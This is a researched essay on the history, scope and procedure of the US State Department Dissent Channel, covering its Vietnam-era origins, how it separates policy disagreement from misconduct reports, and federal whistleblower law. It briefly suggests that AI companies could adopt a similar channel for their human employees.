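# The State Department Dissent Channel as a model for registering policy disagreement, and whether AI developers could use one

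## Why the State Department created a Dissent Channel

The Dissent Channel is a formal way for US State Department employees to tell the Secretary of State that they think a foreign policy is mistaken. An employee sends a memo or cable, called a dissent message, to the Policy Planning Staff, an office under the Secretary that circulates the message to senior officials and drafts the reply. The rules are in section 2 FAM 070 of the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the manual promises "serious, high-level review, and response" and protects dissenters from any penalty.

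The State Department set up the Dissent Channel in 1971 and 1972, during the Vietnam War. It exists for policy disagreement, meaning a claim that a lawful decision, made by the people entitled to make it, is wrong, even if nobody broke a rule. Outside commentators have recommended dissent channels for other agencies too, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Sara Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holly Holzer, who oversaw the channel as deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff. The idea is also relevant to companies that build advanced AI, where an employee may think a decision is badly wrong although it breaks no law or published commitment.

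### What a diplomat could do with a disagreement

Foreign Service officers are the career diplomats of the United States. They staff its embassies and consulates and rotate through jobs in Washington. Abroad, they report on the host country's politics and economy, negotiate with its government, issue visas and explain American policy. Most of them serve presidents of both parties. A foreign minister needs to know that an officer is stating the position of the United States and not a personal view, so officers have to present and defend even the policies they disagree with.

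The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' professional body, wrote to President Richard Nixon in May 1970 about what officers owe the President and the Secretary. The letter, printed in AFSA's magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (1970), said that officers owe them their best advice while a policy is taking shape and "complete support in its implementation" once the President has decided. Officers owe this support because the President is elected. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (1971) asked fellow diplomats, who tended to regard presidents as passing amateurs, whether the American people had elected the diplomats.

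That arrangement depends on someone listening at the advice stage, and many officers doubted that anyone did. At a workshop in 1966, junior officers complained that the Foreign Service suppressed ideas from the lower ranks and that fear of retaliation kept people from dissenting. Some of the caution dated from the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies attacked diplomats as disloyal. *Dissent in the Kissinger Era* (Gurman, 2011) describes the generation that followed as having gone into hibernation.

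The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* lists the choices for an officer who disagrees with a policy today: carry on despite personal views, ask for an assignment unrelated to the policy, send a dissent message, or resign. Before 1971, officers could not send a dissent message, but in addition to the other three choices they could argue informally with superiors or talk to a reporter.

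Informal argument favoured people who already had access. George Ball, a senior official under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, opposed escalation in Vietnam. Berndt and Holzer call his views the worst-kept secret in the department, but the war escalated anyway. Junior officers in Saigon had more difficulty being heard, because a superior had to approve their cables to Washington. Kenneth Quinn, a retired ambassador quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), recalled that officers who expressed doubts about the policy had great difficulty getting their cables approved and sent. Lars Hydle, who worked in the Saigon embassy in 1967, remembered colleagues reworking reports to make the South Vietnamese government look as good as possible. His superiors explained that a negative report might leak and opponents would use it against the policy.

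The journalist David Halberstam wrote that officers who could not get candid reports to policymakers through official channels had even more reason to bring them to reporters like him. Superiors who suppressed reports for fear of leaks therefore ended up causing leaks.

Any officer could at least resign, but one who resigned over a policy gave up any chance of arguing against it from inside. David Jones, a retired officer, counted 266 Foreign Service resignations in 1968, four-fifths of them by junior officers. His total does not separate protests from ordinary departures, so by itself it is weak evidence of protest over Vietnam.

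### The Cambodia letter

On 28 April 1970 Nixon authorised American combat troops to attack communist bases in Cambodia. His Secretary of State, William Rogers, had been arguing for a smaller American effort in the war, and Nixon kept him out of the decision, according to History.com's *This Day In History*. The troops crossed the border from South Vietnam on 1 May. Students went on strike at hundreds of colleges, and on 4 May National Guardsmen shot and killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio.

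State Department employees also protested the operation in a letter to Rogers. Someone leaked the letter to the press while it was circulating for more signatures.

Accounts differ on how many people signed. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) puts the total at some 250 employees, 50 of them Foreign Service officers, which explains most of the disagreement. Bird (1984), in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, gives 50 junior officers, and Berndt and Holzer give more than 50, but both count only diplomats. A report the FBI (1970) sent Nixon on 11 May 1970 supports the larger number. Citing "extremely sensitive sources", it describes a conversation in which the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman asked Ambassador William Sullivan whether he was one of the 250 signers. Sullivan said he was not. Gurman's figure of 20 officers does not fit these accounts. Perhaps 20 people signed before the letter circulated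 more widely, but that is a guess.

Berndt and Holzer also misdate the letter to November 1970. The FBI was already reporting on its signers six months before that, and the letter dates from the last days of April or the first days of May.

Nixon telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, a senior career official at the department, in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers at once. Johnson later said he put the President off. The signers kept their jobs, though Berndt and Holzer describe the pressure to silence them as intense. Gurman's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, in The Nation, quotes Nixon complaining to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger: "We have no discipline in the bureaucracy."

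Nixon had doubted the diplomats' loyalty before the letter. *Managing the Department of State* (2006), a collection from the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes a memorandum from early April 1970 in which Turner Shelton, a former official, told Kissinger that many diplomats remained loyal to earlier presidents. "He's right, of course," Nixon wrote on Kissinger's summary, and he asked for the names of officers who shared his own views so that an aide could advance their careers. By July, at Nixon's direction, Shelton had listed department officials whose loyalty he questioned. In another paper in the collection, however, a Nixon supporter inside the department wrote that the embassies were in near "semi-rebellion" over the President's *domestic* programme but that officers overwhelmingly supported his foreign policy. That paper reached Kissinger with a covering note dated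 28 April, the day of the Cambodia authorisation. If its account was accurate, Cambodia quickly reduced that support.

AFSA wrote its letter to Nixon, promising complete support, in response to the publicity. Some members resented the letter. They thought nobody had any business questioning the Service's loyalty, and that by reaffirming it then, the board had in effect repudiated the signers. The board replied that it was only restating a principle that press coverage might obscure. Neither side dealt with the awkward fact that officers had had hardly any chance to give advice on Cambodia before the decision. The Secretary of State himself had not taken part in it, so an officer with a good argument against the decision had nowhere to take that argument in time.

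### From a right to a procedure

The department's answer came out of reforms already under way. In 1967 Dean Rusk, Rogers's predecessor, had formalised the Open Forum, a voluntary association of younger officers with a mandate to bring new or alternative views into policy debates. That year a group of reformers known as the "Young Turks" won control of AFSA and began to press for changes in how the Service trained, assigned and promoted people.

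They found an ally in William Macomber, the Deputy Under Secretary who ran the department's administration (later accounts usually call him an Under Secretary). He had twice headed the department's office for relations with Congress and had been ambassador to Jordan. The Foreign Service Journal (2003) describes him as a fast-talking Republican whom Rogers trusted and who wanted to break the department out of its "old boy" rut. In January 1970, three months before Cambodia, Macomber launched a review called "Diplomacy for the 70's". Its thirteen task forces worked for more than five months. In a June 1970 editorial, AFSA already expected some of them to propose ways to build disagreement into decisions, such as a standing procedure for arguing the opposing case.

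On 20 November 1970 Rogers received the result, a 610-page volume with more than 500 recommendations. One was that the department establish the general principle that officers were free to submit a dissenting statement.

The White House was moving in the opposite direction in those same weeks. An *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian sets out the sequence. On 28 November Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, sent the President's chief of staff examples of indiscipline at State. On 4 December, according to the chief of staff's diary, Nixon said that the Foreign Service had been "taking on" the President and leaking since Cambodia, and that "it's us or them". Three days later Haig delivered a 23-page description of more than 70 press leaks, which he saw as a consistent pattern of dissent.

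Rogers and Macomber went ahead with Management Reform Bulletin No. 9, of 23 February 1971, which allowed officers who could not agree with a report or recommendation to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The policy appeared in a new section of the Foreign Affairs Manual on openness in the management of overseas posts. Many accounts date the Dissent Channel from the bulletin, but Berndt and Holzer point out that the term does not appear in it. The new section also gave no guidance on who could dissent, where to send a dissent, or what recipients should do with it. Six weeks after the bulletin, diplomats in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan, used the new freedom to send the protest that became famous as the Blood telegram.

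A cable of 4 November 1971 followed with instructions for submitting a dissent, and stressed that dissent should remain "in-house", at least initially. The chairperson of the Open Forum objected that the instructions still did not require the department to act on a dissent. Officers were now formally safe to submit one, but it could still go unread. The Open Forum asked the department to designate an office that would distribute each dissent to a small group of senior officials and respond to its recommendations.

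The department conceded the main point on 8 April 1972, when it officially created the Dissent Channel under that name, with a procedure for submitting messages. It made the Policy Planning Staff responsible for overseeing the channel and acting on the messages. The date comes from the department's newsletter of May 1972. Sources give both 1971 and 1972 as the starting year, and both are defensible, because the right to dissent dates from 1971 and the channel from 1972. Bird counts no messages in 1971 and four in 1972, while Berndt and Holzer count five across the two years. The most likely explanation is that they include the Blood telegram and he does not.

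A third claim is that Dean Rusk created the channel. In June 2016 a department spokesperson told reporters that it had existed since Rusk was Secretary in 1971. Amann points out in *Dean Rusk and the dissent channel* that Rusk had left office in January 1969 and was teaching law in Georgia by 1971. A footnote in the official transcript names Rogers instead. Amann still credits Rusk with the channel, relying on a memorial in a department publication that credits him with both the Open Forum and the Dissent Channel. The dated documents support only the credit for the Open Forum. Rusk formalised the Forum, whose members later secured a procedure for the channel, but Rogers and Macomber created the channel itself.

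### Hearing dissent and keeping it in the house

Macomber was open about having two purposes. Nobody had pushed harder than he had for the right of dissent, he said, in a remark that The Nation quotes, "But we want to keep it in the house." Outsiders noticed the second part at once. On 21 November 1971, less than three weeks after the cable with the first instructions, the *New York Times* ran a story suggesting that the department had designed the channel to curb leaks. Gurman, in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), adds a motive of image: the Nixon administration could present itself to the public as welcoming dissent. (She also argues that the channel has mainly served to contain it.)

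The channel was also meant to give dissenters a hearing. Macomber began his review before Cambodia and before Haig's list of leaks, and the younger officers who pressed for reform wanted a hearing for its own sake. The part of the design that matters most to a dissenter, an office responsible for responding, came from the Open Forum and not from anyone in the White House. Giving dissenters a hearing could also help prevent leaks. If Halberstam was right that blocked reports drove officers to the press, a channel that delivered their views to the top would remove one reason for leaking. But when the leadership reads a dissent, answers it and changes nothing, the author has had a hearing and may still leak, feeling that the department has had its chance.

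The Foreign Service Journal (2017) argues that the channel would not have kept the Cambodia letter out of the newspapers. The department built the channel for people on the losing side of an internal argument, typically an individual officer who works on an issue and cannot get a view through the regular channels. The Cambodia letter was closer to a political statement, and its signers were joining protests that had already spread to more than 200 cities and towns. A confidential reply from the Policy Planning Staff would have been a poor substitute for public protest.

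## How policy disagreement differs from a report of misconduct

A diplomat who thinks an arms sale is a mistake and a diplomat who has seen a colleague take a bribe need to take their concerns to different people, because an investigator can find out whether the colleague took the money but not whether the sale was wise.

A policy disagreement is always about a lawful decision. If the decision broke the law, or the official had no authority to make it, the complaint is a misconduct report, a claim that someone has broken a law, a rule or a binding commitment. Calling a lawful decision mistaken means claiming that another course would have served the country better, so a dissenter should be able to name one. In Berndt and Holzer's definition, a dissenter deliberately presents an alternative that he or she judges will lead to a better outcome. Henry Kissinger, as Secretary of State, drew the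 boundary a little wider. He described the channel as open to officers who disagree with established policy "or who have new policies to recommend" (quoted in Foreign Service Journal, 2011).

Suppose an investigation finds that every official involved in the arms sale followed every law, rule and commitment. That finding would refute a report of misconduct, but it would not weaken a policy disagreement about the sale, because the dissenter never claimed that anyone broke a rule.

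Employees also report factual errors and bring personal grievances, and people easily confuse both with dissent. The table illustrates each category with the same imaginary arms sale.

| Complaint | What would show the complainant right | Who can decide | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy disagreement: "The sale will make war more likely" | Better reasons and forecasts; later events, though these seldom settle it | The officials with authority over the policy | A new decision, or a reply that explains the old one |
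| Misconduct report: "An official took a bribe to approve the sale" | Proof of what the official did, and a rule against it | An inspector general, a prosecutor or a court | Stopping the conduct; discipline or prosecution |
| Report of factual error: "The embassy has miscounted the buyer's troops" | Better evidence about the fact | Someone who knows the subject and can check | Correcting the record and looking again at decisions that relied on it |
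| Personal grievance: "My boss blocked my promotion because I objected" | Evidence of how the boss treated the employee | A personnel office or grievance board | Putting the employee's own position right |

A complaint can move from one category to another as facts come in. Some early dissent messages concerned intelligence reporting from Vietnam. History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed*, an excerpt from the announcement that accompanied the messages' release, describes them as warnings of errors. The National Security Archive, the research group that obtained the messages, used the phrase "Cooking the Books" in its summary. A better count can fix an analyst's mistake, but knowingly reporting the wrong number is misconduct, and the officer who first notices the discrepancy may not know which occurred.

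The column on who can decide matters most for the design of a channel. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have powers to investigate that a policy office lacks, but they have no authority over the policy. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a report for the independent watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quotes the chairman of the inspectors general's council as saying that they "are not to settle policy disputes". The report gives the war in Afghanistan as an example. Diplomats and military officials told a special inspector general that they had profound doubts about the war's aims and the chance of winning it. The inspector general published critical reports on lessons learned, but he testified that this work did not address whether the United States should be in Afghanistan at all.

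### What the Dissent Channel accepts

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (2 FAM 070, 1998) reserves the channel for "dissenting or alternative views on substantive foreign policy matters" and excludes "management or personnel issues that are not significantly related to substantive matters of policy". Complaints about violations of law, mismanagement, fraud, waste or abuse can go to the Inspector General, and arguments about whether a document should be secret have a separate procedure. The Policy Planning Staff may reject a message that falls outside this scope. An employee who is unsure can talk to the staff in confidence before sending anything.

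According to Berndt and Holzer, early Dissent Channel messages raised management problems, waste, fraud and abuse as well as policy disagreements. They say the channel came to handle only foreign policy and its implementation after the department gained an Office of Inspector General in 1986 and Congress passed whistleblower laws. The department could then exclude misconduct reports from the channel because employees could take them elsewhere.

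In 1974, an officer at the embassy in Honduras sent a cable complaining of "blatantly illegal" requests connected with visits by members of Congress, including using a diplomatic pouch to smuggle gemstones and having embassy employees find women to keep the visitors company. The department answered that its current guidance on congressional travel was "adequate", History News Network reports. The officer had reported what sounded like crimes, but the policy office replied as if the officer had only disagreed with the guidance.

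The words "significantly related" leave the other boundary, between foreign policy and management, open to argument. Bird describes a dissent from an officer in Geneva against Gregory Newell, the Reagan administration's assistant secretary for international organisations, who opposed every proposal for new spending by any UN body. The officer thought this rigid rule was often counterproductive. The dispute was about budgets, but it belonged in the channel because Newell opposed them to carry out the President's policy of distrust towards the UN. A dispute over the Geneva mission's own office budget probably would not have belonged there. Practice also seems to have been looser than the rule. Berndt and Holzer found that a relatively high share of dissents in the 1990s concerned the department's administration, at a time when it was short of money and had many plans to reorganise itself.

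The Dissent Channel excludes management issues, even when the disagreement has nothing to do with misconduct. An employee who thinks a department-wide rule on housing or medical clearances is lawful but bad has a policy disagreement, but can't raise it through the channel because it isn't about foreign policy. An April 2021 article in The Foreign Service Journal proposed an "Administrative Dissent Channel" for these disagreements. The deputy secretary responsible for management and resources would run it and draft a substantive reply to every message, in consultation with the offices of the Secretary and the Under Secretary for Management.

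The department already had places to send ideas about administration, so the case for the proposal depended on the duty to reply. The department did not have to respond to posts on its Innovation Portal or, earlier, on the Sounding Board, a forum it had since closed. The DG Direct Channel dealt mostly with individuals' personnel problems, which puts it closer to the grievance row of the table. The proposal predicted that most answers would be "no change in policy" with an explanation, but argued that even these would help because employees would learn why the department had decided as it did. The proposal also shows that the subject of a complaint and the kind of complaint are separate questions. An organisation can exclude some subjects from its channel, but a disagreement about an excluded subject is still a disagreement, and sending it to an investigator will not help.

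### Policy disagreement in US whistleblower law

Congress distinguishes disagreement from misconduct, and mainly protects people who report misconduct. The main provision for the federal civil service, section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, forbids officials to punish an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence that someone has broken a law or rule, abused their authority, or been guilty of gross mismanagement or gross waste. It also covers evidence of "a substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety.

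Another paragraph excludes from the definition of a disclosure any "communication concerning policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority". "Discretionary" means that the law leaves the choice to the official. The exclusion does not apply if the employee reasonably believes that the communication is evidence of a violation, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger.

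The exception repeats the list of protected subjects, so the exclusion, read literally, takes nothing away from an employee who already qualified. Its main effect, and apparently its purpose, is to stop anyone from arguing that plain disagreement qualifies. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach quote a 2012 Senate committee report that traces the issue to a 2003 hearing, where an association of senior federal executives worried that an unrestricted law might protect employees who disclosed disagreements with their managers' lawful decisions. The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* added the exclusion. According to a Justice Department document, the exclusion also covers disclosures to inspectors general.

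The executives had a point, because a manager has to be able to assign work and judge how well people carry out a policy, and that becomes difficult if every objection to the policy brings legal protection. But this concern applies most to objections that employees take outside the agency or use as an excuse for not doing their jobs, and much less to a confidential memo to the Secretary.

The test in the U.S. Code for protecting an employee who reports misconduct is whether a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The employee does not have to prove that anyone did wrong, and the employee's motive does not matter. An official who reports a real violation in the hope of stopping a policy they are angry about is still a whistleblower.

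An employee who attacks the policy itself must meet a much higher standard. According to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, requires the employee to show that the policy's impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people". They list four failed attempts between 2015 and 2017, by employees of the Interior, Energy, Commerce and Transportation departments. The standard almost guarantees failure, since policy disagreements are usually about matters that reasonable people debate.

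The Constitution adds little protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop managers from disciplining public employees for what they say as part of their official duties.

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach concluded that employees who dissent on policy can rely only on a patchwork of agency rules. One part of section 2302 might still help them, because it protects the use of any "appeal, complaint, or grievance right" that a law, rule or regulation grants, and an agency's dissent channel could perhaps count as one. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers, told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that this interpretation was untested. In its rules on public statements, the State Department's manual exempts both dissent channel views and whistleblower disclosures from advance review,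 but lists them as separate categories.

The investigators recommended that Congress state plainly that using a dissent channel is a protected activity, and that it protect more communication about policy outside these channels, including to Congress and to colleagues. Title 5 governs the civil service, so they noted that parallel changes could be made for the Foreign Service, which has its own law. The first protection is easier to defend because it would cover the use of a channel rather than the opinion expressed, so a manager could still decide the policy and require everyone to carry it out. The wider protection is open to the objection the executives raised in 2003.

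The distinction also affects what an employee may do while waiting for an answer. Employees must carry out lawful orders they disagree with, but section 2302 protects them if they refuse an order that would require them to break the law. An employee who refuses an order they wrongly believe is illegal may not have that protection.

### Cases on both sides of the line

In July 1972 Alexander Peaslee, the principal officer at the US consulate in Halifax, Canada, sent a dissent message about My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in 1968. He was retiring after 29 years in government and used the Dissent Channel to explain why, since retiring officers no longer had to write to the Secretary with their reasons. In *Dissent Message U.S. Government Responsibility for My Lai* (Peaslee, 1972), he charged that the executive branch had taken no step of its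 own to discipline the unit responsible, and that the Army had moved reluctantly after people outside the executive branch forced the issue. He cited veterans' testimony about systematic electrical torture, beatings and murder, and compared My Lai with Lidice, a Czech village that the Nazis destroyed in 1942.

The message made several kinds of claim at once. The claim that American units tortured prisoners is an allegation of crime, which investigators could check and were checking. An Army task force was compiling about 9,000 pages on war crimes in the early 1970s, and the files and related records detail 141 instances of abuse of detainees and prisoners, according to an article carried by History News Network. The Army did not make the abuses public, and few of the wrongdoers were punished. The claim that the government ought to discipline such units is about policy. Peaslee was poorly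 placed in Halifax to gather evidence of the alleged crimes, but could argue from there that the government should respond to them.

Peaslee's central accusation is harder to classify as either policy disagreement or a report of misconduct. Governments normally have discretion over whom to investigate and prosecute, which would make the inaction a policy he disagreed with. But he argued from the war crimes trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo that officials are responsible for crimes committed by troops under their command. If he was right, the inaction was itself a violation. Neither he nor the office reading his message could settle that legal question.

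William Cargo, who headed the Planning and Coordination Staff, as the Policy Planning Staff was then called, replied eleven days later. Peaslee had asked for a copy of his messages to go to every Foreign Service officer. Cargo acknowledged receiving them and said that senior officials had seen them, but that the department would keep restricting them because the channel was for internal views. He did not respond to their substance. Today's scope rule would send the allegations of crime to the State Department's Inspector General, who has no authority over the Army either. The channel could have led the Secretary of State to raise the matter with the President or the Secretary of Defense, whether the message was classed as policy disagreement or as a report of misconduct.

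Other early dissenters came close to alleging misconduct. In a 1972 message, dissenters objected to bombing storage facilities at Haiphong, a North Vietnamese port, and called it a breach of "the spirit if not the letter" of the stated policy of leaving the war. They thought the government was going back on its word, not just that the bombing was unwise. They were not alleging a violation, since a stated policy is not binding in the way a law is, but a useful reply would have had to explain whether the policy had changed. It will be just as hard to separate disagreement from a report of misconduct wherever an organisation publishes commitments in loose language, as AI companies often do.

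An employee may also believe that a decision is both foolish and illegal. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned from a text message that his agency was cancelling marshals' overnight missions to save money on hotels. He thought this was dangerous during a hijacking alert and broke a law requiring marshals on high-risk flights, so he told a reporter. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the agency fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information, and the Merit Systems Protection Board found his disclosure unprotected because the law specifically prohibited it. The Court ruled for him in 2015 based on its reading of the secrecy rules, and did not decide whether cancelling the missions was lawful.

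With a decision like that one, it is sensible to make the legal claim and the policy claim separately, because either can succeed without the other. If the lawyers find that the agency may cancel the missions, the argument that cancelling them is dangerous still needs an answer. Nobody has to prove the danger if the lawyers find that the agency may not cancel them. An employee who combines the claims risks having a legal opinion treated as settling both.

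Sometimes a policy disagreement involves a legal claim that nobody knows about at the time. Amelia Shaw, a Foreign Service officer, spent six months getting approval for a cable urging the department to ask Congress to change a citizenship standard for the children of unmarried American mothers abroad. The standard was then in force, and the department did not change its position. In 2017 the Supreme Court held the standard unconstitutional, as Van Schooten and Schwellenbach note. A complaint has to be sent through some channel when an employee makes it, though a court ruling years later may change how it would be classified.

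Some policy disagreements also rest on forecasts, which cannot be confirmed when they are made. In July 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul sent a dissent message about the coming American withdrawal. *Blinken's Breach of Faith*, an opinion article in The American Conservative written before members of Congress had seen the message, reports that it was believed to warn that the Afghan government could fall and to advise an earlier withdrawal date. In July, readers could check the facts behind such a warning, but not whether it would prove right. The government fell in August, but that does not prove that an earlier withdrawal would have gone better.

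A prediction that a lawful decision will lead to disaster is a policy disagreement, and often the most important kind. It is also where the legal distinction between disagreement and whistleblowing is least clear, because the law protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety even if nobody has broken a rule. An employee who can describe the danger concretely may therefore count as a whistleblower, while a colleague with an equally serious but more general fear may not. The colleague then has a reason to sound more certain than the evidence allows. A dissent channel can ask for more useful information, such as how likely the author thinks the disaster is, by when it would happen, and what early sign would show that the forecast was wrong.

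### What is lost when disagreement needs a violation

The line between disagreement and misconduct can be drawn between individual claims but not between whole messages, because one page can contain an accusation, a correction and an argument about policy. The Foreign Service Journal of June 2003 treats fraud hotlines and the Inspector General as "one facet of the dissent spectrum", which is fair from the employee's side, since both routes take courage and both can annoy a boss. But the routes differ for the recipient, because an inspector general cannot change a foreign policy and the Policy Planning Staff cannot run a criminal investigation. The staff's power to reject a message that does not fit is therefore a weak point in the rules. It would be safer for the office that receives a mixed message to divide it and pass on the parts it cannot handle, because the employee may not know enough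 to sort them.

If an organisation listens only to reports of violations, an employee who disagrees with a policy has to find a rule that somebody broke. A diplomat who thinks an arms sale will start a war ends up reporting a missed paperwork deadline instead. The investigator finds that the paperwork was a day late, or not late at all, and closes the case. The officials responsible for the sale never have to consider whether it will start a war. They may also have spent weeks defending themselves against an accusation the diplomat did not much care about, which is unlikely to make them more willing to listen next time.

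If employees can only report misconduct, many who disagree with a policy will keep quiet because they can't identify a broken rule or don't want to accuse a colleague they think is honest but wrong. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises large banks, described staff who before the financial crisis "saw issues but did not respond" and feared contradicting their superiors. The reviewers recommended a formal channel for turning "systemic concerns" into recommendations for action. A hotline for violations would have been little use to a bank supervisor worried that many separate, permitted risks were adding up.

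## How a dissent is filed, answered or decided

Suppose a political officer at an American embassy thinks that a planned arms sale will make war more likely, and the ambassador disagrees. The officer can send the argument to the Secretary of State through the Dissent Channel and get a reply, but nobody has to decide whether the officer is right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the American nuclear industry, by contrast has a procedure that ends in a formal decision on an employee's objection.

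The U.S. Department of State's *2 FAM 070 Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the procedure, which seems to have changed little since. The Congressional Research Service described the same deadlines in 2017. Best's request for the department's 2016 and 2017 dissent messages, *State Dissent Channel 2016 (2017 partial)*, quoted the rule on proper use in its 1998 wording. The manual's chapter on overseas posts, the U.S. Department of State's *2 FAM 110 Post Organization* (2026), still refers staff to 2 FAM 070. It also repeats the promise of February 1971 almost word for word, but changes "officers" to "persons" in saying who is free to dissent and names the Dissent Channel.

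### Writing and sending the message

In 1998 the channel was open to US citizens who worked for the State Department, the US Information Agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, or USAID, which ran foreign aid. Contractors could not use it, and retirees could use it only if the department had rehired them. The government later merged the information and arms control agencies into the department, and in 2017 the Congressional Research Service listed only State and USAID employees as eligible. The second Trump administration has since dismantled USAID, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026).

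The citizenship requirement excludes most of the people who work for the department. In 2017 the department had 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees and 50,400 locally employed staff, most of them citizens of the countries where they worked. A local employee may know better than anyone else in the embassy how a neighbouring country will react to the arms sale, but can only tell an American colleague, who may or may not put it in a dissent.

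An eligible officer is expected to try the ordinary routes first. Under the U.S. Department of State rule, employees and their supervisors "should make every effort" to report differing views through normal cables, and the channel is for views that cannot be reported fully and in time that way. The officer who opposes the arms sale would first argue against it in embassy meetings, and perhaps ask the ambassador to send Washington a cable that sets out both opinions. Berndt and Holzer add that an officer may use the channel sooner when time is short. Amelia Shaw, who wrote the cable on citizenship law, said in The Foreign Service Journal (2015) that the channel was the "last card" of officers who had tried everything else.

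Starting with the ordinary routes makes sense, since an embassy can settle most disagreements itself and the Secretary has time for only a few. But the rule sets no standard for when an officer has tried them hard enough. The Policy Planning Staff can reject a message if its author had another channel available, so a cautious officer could still be asking for meetings when the government signs the sale. The staff's offer of a confidential conversation helps, because the officer can find out beforehand whether the message is likely to qualify.

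The message is a telegram or a memo to the director of the Policy Planning Staff. Its first line gives the author's name and post, so the director always knows who wrote it. The subject line must begin with "Dissent Channel", and the author must not add any of the department's other labels that restrict who reads a cable. Labelling the message incorrectly can delay it or send it to people who should not see it.

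The author also chooses the message's classification, or level of secrecy. The Congressional Research Service notes that this choice has to follow the government's normal classification system, so an officer who relies on secret reporting about the buyer's army has to mark the message accordingly. According to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, officials in the channel's early days required every dissent memo to be top secret.

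Other officials normally have to approve the text of an embassy cable, a step called clearance, but a dissent message does not need it. The U.S. Department of State encourages authors to discuss their views with a supervisor but does not require it. If the author gives the message to the embassy to send, the ambassador or a deputy must authorise it promptly, but this does not imply agreement. An ambassador who held up a dissent message, as superiors in Saigon once held up pessimistic reports, would be breaking the rules, and the author could report the delay to the Inspector General.

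### From receipt to reply

The Policy Planning Staff has to send copies of a dissent immediately to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs (the department's third-ranking official), the Executive Secretary, and the chair of the Open Forum, the employee group that pressed for the channel in 1971. If the author works for another agency, the head of that agency gets a copy too.

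The director of the staff can also send the message to other senior officials, either to inform them or to get help with the reply. Under the U.S. Department of State rule, the director must first consider the author's wishes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the author may ask the staff to limit or widen the distribution, depending on the subject. The department can refuse, as it did when Alexander Peaslee wanted wider circulation in 1972. The rule also doesn't let an author keep a message from any of the officials who receive every dissent.

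The officer with doubts about the arms sale might find this choice difficult. Sending the message to more people makes it more likely to reach the officials who know most about the buyer, including some who would agree with it, but more people will then know who wrote it.

The director must acknowledge the message within two working days and should normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, or six to twelve weeks. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach give the limit as 60 days rather than 60 working days, which would make the latest normal reply due more than three weeks sooner. The acknowledgement is useful to the author partly because nobody else may confirm that the message exists. In the Foreign Service Journal (2026), a winner of a 2025 dissent award for a Dissent Channel message from USAID's mission in Mexico says the Secretary of State publicly denied that the cable existed.

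The chair of the Open Forum has to clear the reply before it goes out. The chair judges whether the department has followed the rules, not the foreign policy itself. This check may no longer work as it did in 1998. As of April 2025, the manual's entries on the Open Forum and the Policy Planning Staff contained only a note that the State Department was reviewing them.

The department's handling of dissents has varied considerably. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said in October 2021 that he was reading and responding to every dissent, according to Berndt and Holzer. Thomas Boyatt, who led the department's work on Cyprus, sent a message dated 9 August 1974 and received a reply on 9 December, which Van Schooten and Schwellenbach put well past the deadline. Joseph Cassidy, who criticised the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the 2003 invasion, remembers hearing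 that officials had raised his message at a National Security Council meeting, but he does not recall a formal reply.

A reply can also arrive on time but not address the argument. One dissenter in 1975 called his answer "mealy-mouthed", and several former employees told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that more recent replies may just restate the administration's position. The two investigators conclude that such replies are common. They may be right, but the department publishes nothing about how it handles messages, and dissenters disappointed by a reply have more reason to talk to a watchdog group than satisfied ones. The rule requires a "substantive" reply but does not define the word.

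### What the department does not owe the dissenter

The department must reply to a dissent, but nothing in 2 FAM 070 suspends a policy while the department considers one, so the government can complete a disputed arms sale on the day the message arrives. This matters most for one kind of dissent that Berndt and Holzer identify, in which the author knows or suspects that senior leaders have made a decision and asks them to reconsider before they take final action. The department has 60 working days, or twelve weeks, to reply, which can easily be too long for that. If it had taken all of that time to answer the Kabul embassy's warning of July 2021, the reply would have come after the Afghan government fell.

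The dissenter does not get an independent judge either. The Policy Planning Staff works for the Secretary, and its director may ask the officials who made the disputed policy to help draft the answer. Their knowledge of the subject is a good reason to consult them, but they also have the most to defend. Sometimes the director has a stake as well. Jeremy Lewin, who left the post in late October 2026, had taken part in dismantling USAID, according to IBTimes UK. While he was director, he was responsible for the reply to any dissent against that policy.

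Dissenters cannot appeal on the policy itself. They can go to the Inspector General over reprisal, a leak, or deliberate delay in sending the message, but the U.S. Department of State rule provides no way to complain that the reply was weak or missed the point. The chair of the Open Forum, who monitors the channel, could perhaps object to a reply that ignored the dissent altogether.

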